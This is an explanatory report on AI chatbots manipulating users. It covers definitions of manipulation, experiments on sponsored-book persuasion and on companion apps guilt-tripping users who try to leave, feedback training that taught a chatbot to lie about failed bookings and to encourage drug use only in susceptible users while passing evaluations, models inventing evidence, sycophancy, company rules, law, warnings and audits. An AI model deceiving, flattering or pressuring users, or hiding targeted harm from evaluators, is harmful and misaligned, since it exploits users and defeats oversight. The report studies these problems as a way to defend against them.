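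Noggle himself proposes that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential and says it avoids the counterexamples to the first two, but later rejects it. Lying is the simplest kind of trickery, but a manipulator can also make people feel guilty about nothing or worry too much about a small risk. The app's plea is trickery if nothing will actually be lonely. The thirty facts are trickery if the person who chose them knows of good objections and wants the resident to think there are none. Someone who believed there were no good objections could give her the same facts without manipulating her.

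This works well for people, but with a chatbot it is unclear whose standards matter. The model may have no view about what the resident should believe, and the operator who wrote its instructions will probably never see the conversation.

The remaining account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The manipulator makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. This covers nagging and sulking, which needn't involve any false belief. The app's plea would also count as manipulation, even if the app really could be lonely. But the account doesn't cover the thirty facts or most lies.

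A definition that counts either trickery or pressure as manipulation handles these cases best, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Both may involve carelessness about how people come to change their minds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim at a result and be reckless about how to get it. Some of the persuasion training in the *Science* experiments fits that description, because it selected whichever reply seemed likely to change the participant's mind most, whether or not the reply contained a good reason.

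### Is it manipulative to say "trust me"?

Asking someone to accept a claim without checking it is not always manipulative. A speaker who says "trust me" is asking openly, and needn't be tricking anyone if they are reliable. When a skin doctor tells a worried patient to trust her that a mole is harmless, she is pointing to her own competence, which is a good reason to believe her. The patient probably couldn't judge the mole himself.

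But the speaker has to deserve trust on the question at hand. Suppose a chatbot has correctly answered hundreds of the resident's questions, and an operator then instructs it to praise the bus lane. Its record gives her almost no reason to believe this answer, because it would now praise the lane whether or not the lane worked. If it says "trust me", the operator is tricking her into relying on that record, even if the lane does turn out to shorten journeys.

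An appeal to trust can be manipulative even when the trust is deserved. The resident's friend, who is usually right about the city, might say, "After all these years, you still don't believe me?" His record is a good reason to believe him, but the remark works by making her afraid of hurting him. The Stanford entry's list also includes making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's. But telling someone who often misreads timetables that she does is honest, because she has reason to doubt herself.

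An appeal to trust seems fair when the speaker's track record covers the question and the listener can ask about that record without being penalized. A chatbot can easily let users ask, but they can rarely tell whether its record covers their question.

### Definitions that researchers can apply to AI

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes two forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and rules of thumb or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's ability to make good decisions for themselves.

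This definition applies to a chatbot's words, so nobody has to decide whether the chatbot intends anything. But the thirty facts seem to fit both halves of the definition, because each fact is relevant and true while the selection misrepresents the evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming a client about their body.

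They also distinguish harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. On their view, manipulating people wrongs them to some extent even if it leaves them better off. Rational persuasion can lead to a bad outcome without wronging anyone, for example when someone gives a child a nutritious meal for good reasons, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They discuss four criteria that definitions use, and the difficulty of measuring each:

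- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It may never learn to act on that incentive. It may also manipulate people without one, for instance by imitating manipulative text written by humans.
- **Intent.** Here this means that the system behaves as if it were planning how to achieve some objective, and not just by chance. Researchers could change the situation so that its usual behaviour stops working, then see whether it finds another way to influence people.
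- **Covertness.** People don't know how the system is trying to change them. Asking them whether they noticed is an unreliable test, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.
- **Harm.** Researchers have to compare people with how they would have been without the system. Comparing them with how they were before isn't enough, since a good news service also changes what people believe.

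It helps to distinguish a company's incentives from its model's. A company that sells subscriptions to a companion app has an incentive to make users feel guilty about leaving. The model has that incentive only if subscriptions or time spent in the app affected its training.

### Chatbots that sell books

Shopping experiments can measure hidden influence from what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

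The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could name the books the system had favoured. People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
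| Chatbot told to persuade, with a label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot barely changed the rate by itself, but the rate more than doubled when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. The label and warning reduced the rate by 5.7 points, which could be chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one, and the result doesn't show that labels are useless. They also tested the label about three weeks later, on a separate group of people.

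The models rarely invented facts about the books. More often they praised the sponsored books and undersold the others by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. Underselling the alternatives was the tactic most strongly linked to success, although the researchers didn't assign tactics at random. This resembles the case of the thirty facts, except that people thought they were getting neutral advice.

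Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction, but the evidence for this is weak. Most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which book they got. The 5-point drop also means roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

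The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so these participants probably lost little. A company that steered people towards unsuitable loans in the same way could do much more damage, but people might be more careful when choosing a loan.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with an app and then say goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps.

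In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently do without them.

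The audit doesn't show that the companies planned these tactics. The models might have learned them from fiction, or from training that rewarded longer conversations. Either way, a company that knows about the tactics and keeps them is responsible for them.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot wished them a peaceful day, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said it had one more thing to tell them before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. They stayed for 42 seconds when it said "I exist solely for you" and for 63 seconds when it pretended to grab their arm.

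People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. Curiosity seemed to explain the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger helped explain why people replied to the others. Of the participants who kept writing and whose messages the researchers examined, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

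A minute or so is a small effect, and part of it may be politeness. "Have a peaceful day" needs no answer, but most people would reply to someone who had one more thing to say. A fairer comparison would be a friendly question that put no pressure on the user. On the other hand, these participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt had no detectable effect on them, but it might affect someone who had talked to the same companion for a year.

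### Counting manipulative tactics

A chatbot can use manipulative tactics without changing anyone's mind. A Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India measured tactics and effects separately (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, while another had the same goal but was told not to deceive people. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

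The researchers used a language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perceptions. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ reliably in how much they changed people's views or behaviour on policy. The manipulative version was more effective on some measures in the finance and health experiments. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change and attacks on other groups with more, but the tactics may not have caused these differences.

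The 8.8% covers only the eight tactics, so it isn't the share of replies that were manipulative. The tactics don't include selecting facts that favour one side, which every version did, including the control cards. All the conversations with the model were manipulative on the hidden-influence account, because participants didn't know its goal, but far fewer were on the pressure account. The safest conclusion is that the more obvious tactics add little to what a capable model can achieve by arguing one side.

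### Distorted judgement in everyday conversations

In ordinary use, people may also come to believe or do things they would reject on reflection, without anyone trying to make them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions.

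Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of problem was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Usually Claude had agreed too readily with what users already suspected, for instance that someone was spying on them, rather than inventing something itself. Users often built on each confirmation.

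A few conversations showed signs of actual harm. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such signs were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. But people in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to act rashly, so this link doesn't show that attachment made users more vulnerable. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed regret that came later.

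Most of this isn't manipulation on any of the four accounts, since users asked for the advice and nobody had a hidden goal. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone else isn't wrong in itself. But the results suggest that people can lose control of their own judgement if a chatbot keeps giving them what they ask for, even if nobody deceives or pressures them.

### Training a model to find susceptible users

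A model can also learn to manipulate people from the feedback they give it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A chatbot based on a small Llama model talked to the simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

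Within a few cycles, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking system had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In simulated therapy, it also learned to encourage drug use if users rewarded it for doing so.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why so few users are enough, suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs up for honest advice, and the other two give one only for encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone honest advice gets 98 thumbs up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart can get all 100. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for telling them apart, however few susceptible users there are.

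This makes the problem hard to find. An evaluator who tests the chatbot as an ordinary user will see good advice, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Adding safety examples to training improved the chatbot's scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes had side effects. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its failures but began talking users out of booking.

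Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones. The researchers wrote hints of gullibility into the susceptible users' backgrounds, although the result held without any explicit statement that these users were gullible. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Later work with real users supports part of the argument. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort judgement got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false. Ratings were below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, which they often regretted.

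Developers don't train on raw ratings alone, however. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It scored up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited bad advice, and selecting the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common such advice was. Better training signals may therefore remove most of the reward for exploiting people without strongly discouraging it. Neither result shows that any public chatbot has learned to single out susceptible users. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, partly trained on thumbs-up ratings, flattered users in general.

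### Grok and South Africa

Someone with access to a chatbot's instructions can steer it much more directly. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, brought up a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed its system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and said it would publish Grok's system prompts.

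This steering was crude. The instruction was hidden, but it produced replies so out of place that users noticed within hours, and there is no evidence that it changed anyone's mind. A more careful instruction would have applied only when users asked about South Africa, and would have told the chatbot which true facts to mention and which to leave out. Users would then have seen no odd replies. In the book experiment, people were much worse at naming the favoured books when the model was told to hide its intent.

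The episode also showed how few people it takes to mislead many users. A political party that wants to mislead voters has to persuade its canvassers to do it, and some may refuse or talk to a journalist. Whoever edits a chatbot's system prompt can change what it tells all its users at once. A model may refuse some instructions, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories, but only if its developer trained it to.

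### Deception, attachment or control?

Deception by itself is probably not the largest risk. In the experiments on political argument, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, and critics can disprove a false claim. A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which facts to present. This is harder to prove, and fact-checkers often miss it.

Exploiting people's attachment to an AI may do the most harm to individuals. The evidence that attachment makes people believe new claims is still weak, but companion apps already discourage people from leaving, and signs of actual harm in Claude's conversations were more common among attached users. Those most at risk are probably lonely or in crisis, so the average effect in a large sample could be tiny even if a few people suffered badly.

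For society, control of the model seems the larger risk, because whoever controls it can decide whether to use either of the other methods. In the book experiment, 27% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot just showed those books first, and 61% did when it tried to sell them. Only the chatbot's instructions had changed. Control can also make people safer, since a developer can require a chatbot to be accurate or to let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

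The main argument against this ranking is that a model trained on user feedback can learn to exploit people without anyone telling it to, so replacing a dishonest operator with an honest one wouldn't fix the problem. But somebody still chose the feedback, and that person is better placed than any user to find out what the model learned from it.

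## Limits on how AI systems may influence their users

Developers and operators can do more than users to prevent manipulation, but they first have to decide which kinds of influence to allow. It is easy to agree that a chatbot shouldn't lie or use guilt to keep people talking, but harder to decide whether it should change minds only through reasons that users can inspect or may also rely on trust it has earned, as a good doctor does.

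### Reasons or earned trust?

A reason that the resident can check protects her even if the chatbot is dishonest. If it says that buses spend a third of each trip in a queue, she can time them, and editing the system prompt won't change her measurements. A good track record gives her less protection, because an operator may have changed the chatbot's instructions since it earned that record. The same model also talks to millions of people, who will all share its mistakes if they defer to it.

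The best argument for allowing earned trust is that doing without it takes users a lot of time and may not help them. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and spends six minutes checking each answer loses an hour a day. She may be no wiser for it, because most people can't judge a drug trial or a tax rule for themselves. Giving reasons rarely removes the need for trust, because when a chatbot supports its case with 37 facts, the user has to take its word for most of them.

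People who want AI systems to give checkable reasons can reply that a few users will check the answers, and the rest only need to be able to. This works for an encyclopedia because everyone reads the same page, so one careful reader can get an error corrected for all. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a mistake that one person catches may remain in everyone else's answers. To give users similar protection, someone would have to test the chatbot on many questions and publish how often it is right about each subject.

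People can also combine AI advice with advice from people they know. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how the persuasion researcher David Rand chose candidates in a local school board election. He gave an AI an hour-long video of a campaign forum, asked which candidates best matched his values, and checked his choices with friends who knew more about local politics. Rand warned that AI tends to reflect users' biases back at them. Friends can help with this, but less so if they share those biases.

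It seems reasonable for a chatbot to rely on the trust it has earned when someone can score its answers and users can find out the score, as with bus times or drug interactions. No such score exists for advice on how to vote, so a chatbot giving it should offer reasons and leave the choice to the user.

### What developers have written

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith want people to be able to depend on AI for information as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even when they can't easily verify it, as long as the source is reliable and people's trust in it depends on that reliability. They also accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

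Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through selective emphasis. That would rule out giving the resident thirty one-sided facts as if they were a fair summary. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude should treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

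OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a similar document, but it describes the assistant as a tool for users and developers. It says the assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or emphasising some views over others. By default, the assistant should describe the significant views on a disputed question, giving more space to those with wider acceptance and stronger evidence. It may still persuade on request. If a user says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change her mind, it should try.

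The words "of its own" leave a large gap, because an operator can supply the agenda. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it complies. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic also generally lets operators change Claude's political defaults, within limits. The table compares the two sets of rules.

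| Situation | Anthropic's rule for Claude | OpenAI's rule for its models |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a one-sided argument | Allowed | Allowed |
| An operator wants a political slant | Generally allowed, but not deception that could harm users | Generally allowed, though some deception breaks its usage policies |
| An operator wants to hide which model it uses | Claude may decline to say, but may not deny being Claude | The model may say it doesn't know |
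| A user becomes emotionally dependent | Claude should give support while caring that the person has other support too | The model may not undermine human relationships, whatever an operator says |

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover a transport company's chatbot that runs on the same model.

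Google DeepMind has a different kind of rule, based on what a model can do. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. OpenAI tracked persuasion in a similar way until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks and left it to other policies. A threshold can lead a company to add safeguards before it releases a dangerous model, but a model well below the threshold could still pressure lonely users into staying online.

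### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or fail to carry over to new situations. The company has published tests that cover as many of the rules as possible with a few examples each. It reports that newer models comply better, though part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few short examples can't show how a model influences someone over several months.

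Outside experiments suggest that the documents are a poor guide to what models will do. Anthropic forbids operators to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them, but when researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 that it could invent evidence, it used false claims to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored or refused the same instruction, even though OpenAI lets operators override its default rule against lying.

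The companies also have evidence from real conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. At most about 25 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and at most about five included a request that broke Anthropic's election rules. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which also uses Anthropic's data, likewise found that users get information rather than recommendations.

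By Election Day, people were using Claude much more for politics. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations that day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a slanted answer could have more influence there than in a race for governor.

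These figures are weak evidence that Claude follows Anthropic's rules, because they mostly measure what users asked for. A user who asks only where the candidates stand can still get a slanted answer. Sharma and colleagues' study of distorted judgement is a better test because they also examined what Claude wrote. They found conversations in which Claude agreed too readily.

### What EU law prohibits

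Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion app every evening for a year. It often tells him how much it looks forward to seeing him, and over the year he spends €3,000 on upgrades and virtual gifts. To show that the app broke the rule on manipulative techniques, a regulator would have to prove four things:

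- The app used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting his behaviour, by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision.
- They caused him to make a decision that he would not otherwise have made.
- This caused significant harm to him or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

The case would be fairly easy if the app had falsely told him one night that it would be deleted unless he paid €3,000. The regulator could point to the lie, his decision to pay and the money he lost. But his bond with the app grew over a year. Each message may have been harmless by itself, and he knew all along that he was paying for software. Nobody can say how much he would have spent on a less affectionate app. He may also say that he enjoyed the year and does not regret spending the money.

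Some parts of the law do take gradual influence into account. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can build up over time. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended this. The ban also protects groups, so a regulator might not have to prove what one man would have done otherwise. If the company had randomly given half its users a warmer version, and those users had spent much more than the rest, its own records would be good evidence that the warmth had changed their behaviour. The regulator would still have to show that the warmth was manipulative and that the spending did significant harm.

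Article 5 separately prohibits AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. The prohibition covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Under the guidelines, loneliness of the kind anyone may experience doesn't count as such a situation, though exploiting it could still break the rule on manipulative techniques. Many users attached to an AI system would therefore get no extra protection.

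The law is even less useful against covert political persuasion. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. An operator that secretly gives the resident one-sided facts about the bus lane may well be manipulating her. But if she only changes her mind about journey times, or votes differently on a local plan, it would be hard to show that she suffered significant harm.

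### US laws on companion chatbots

Recent US state laws are easier to enforce because they require specific actions. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

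California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements for suicidal users. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for a human. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The reminders may protect people who are confused about what they are talking to, but they are unlikely to reduce attachment much. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew attached to a chatbot that they knew was an AI. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes a day would also never see the three-hour reminder.

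Legislators have considered regulating the relationship more directly. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, lists manipulative techniques that operators should stop chatbots from using on minors, including excessive praise meant to create attachment and expressions of loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. Regulators can look for such messages without proving what a particular user would otherwise have done. However, a list like this doesn't cover a chatbot that avoids these techniques but uses a child's affection to promote a product or an opinion.

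### Warning users

Literacy training is aimed at users, rather than at the developers and operators whom laws and company rules govern. The best direct test of such training is Reed Orchinik and David Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, though the training was only a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

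In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance.

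Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, which was not reliably more than the general warning did. The chatbot's side was probably obvious anyway once it started arguing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

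Orchinik and Rand's figure of a 48% reduction is probably less precise than it looks. It averages the percentage reductions across topics. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning took away 2.1 points, only a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The two averages weight the topics differently. The warning clearly helped, but "about half" may overstate the effect. People also read the warning just before the conversation and answered questions just after, and it might do less once they had seen it many times.

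A good warning should make people doubt misleading chatbots more than honest ones. This warning didn't significantly lower general trust in AI, but every chatbot in the experiments had instructions to persuade, and most of the questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. The experiments therefore can't show whether warned users would also reject accurate corrections, as users did after DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about political bias.

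### Helping trust follow accuracy

Other remedies are meant to make people rely on a chatbot more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The best evidence that accuracy feedback can help comes from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which only people who got feedback learned to trust a bad adviser less.

Whether visible sources help is less clear. The checking button that Liao and Sundar tested lowered trust, but all the answers in their study were false, so any fall in trust looked like an improvement. A better test would mix true and false answers and measure whether checking raised trust in the true ones. It would also record how many people opened the sources.

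A developer could also show users how often its chatbot has been right on similar questions. This is still only a proposal, and it would work best for subjects where answers soon prove right or wrong. For the bus lane, the chatbot could show how often its forecasts for other cities came true. If someone other than the developer had checked the figures, the resident would have some of the evidence she needs to decide whether to trust its forecasts.

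### Auditing for hidden steering

Users can't easily tell whether an operator has changed a chatbot's instructions, but outside auditors might be able to by sending the same questions hundreds of times, from different accounts and on different days, and looking for changes in the answers. They would have to repeat the questions because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. If a new instruction raised the share of favourable answers about bus lanes from 50% to 60%, auditors would need nearly 400 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

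Even then, they would know only that the answers had changed. The developer might have released a new model, or the chatbot might have found a new study. Auditors could narrow down the cause by asking the underlying model the same questions without the operator's instructions. If only the operator's version had changed, the instructions would be the likely reason. This test would not reveal a slant that the developer had trained into the model.

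The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues showed that repeated testing can find open manipulation, but hidden steering is harder to find. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the chatbot seldom mentioned basic income, and a second model checked these mentions. If a mention in a reply's last paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. Auditors who didn't know the subject in advance might have needed thousands of ordinary conversations to notice a pattern. The researchers argue that open persuasion, which had much more effect, would also be easier to regulate.

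Auditors who pose as typical users would also miss a chatbot that misleads only susceptible people, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did. Someone has to look at real conversations to find such a chatbot. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude. To protect privacy, Claude read the conversations and answered the researchers' questions about each one. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse its models.

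This pilot research project was not an audit for hidden steering, but auditors could use the same method. They would need more independence, because Anthropic chose groups it already had relationships with. They would also need people or another company's model to read some of the conversations, since Claude might not notice a slant it shares.
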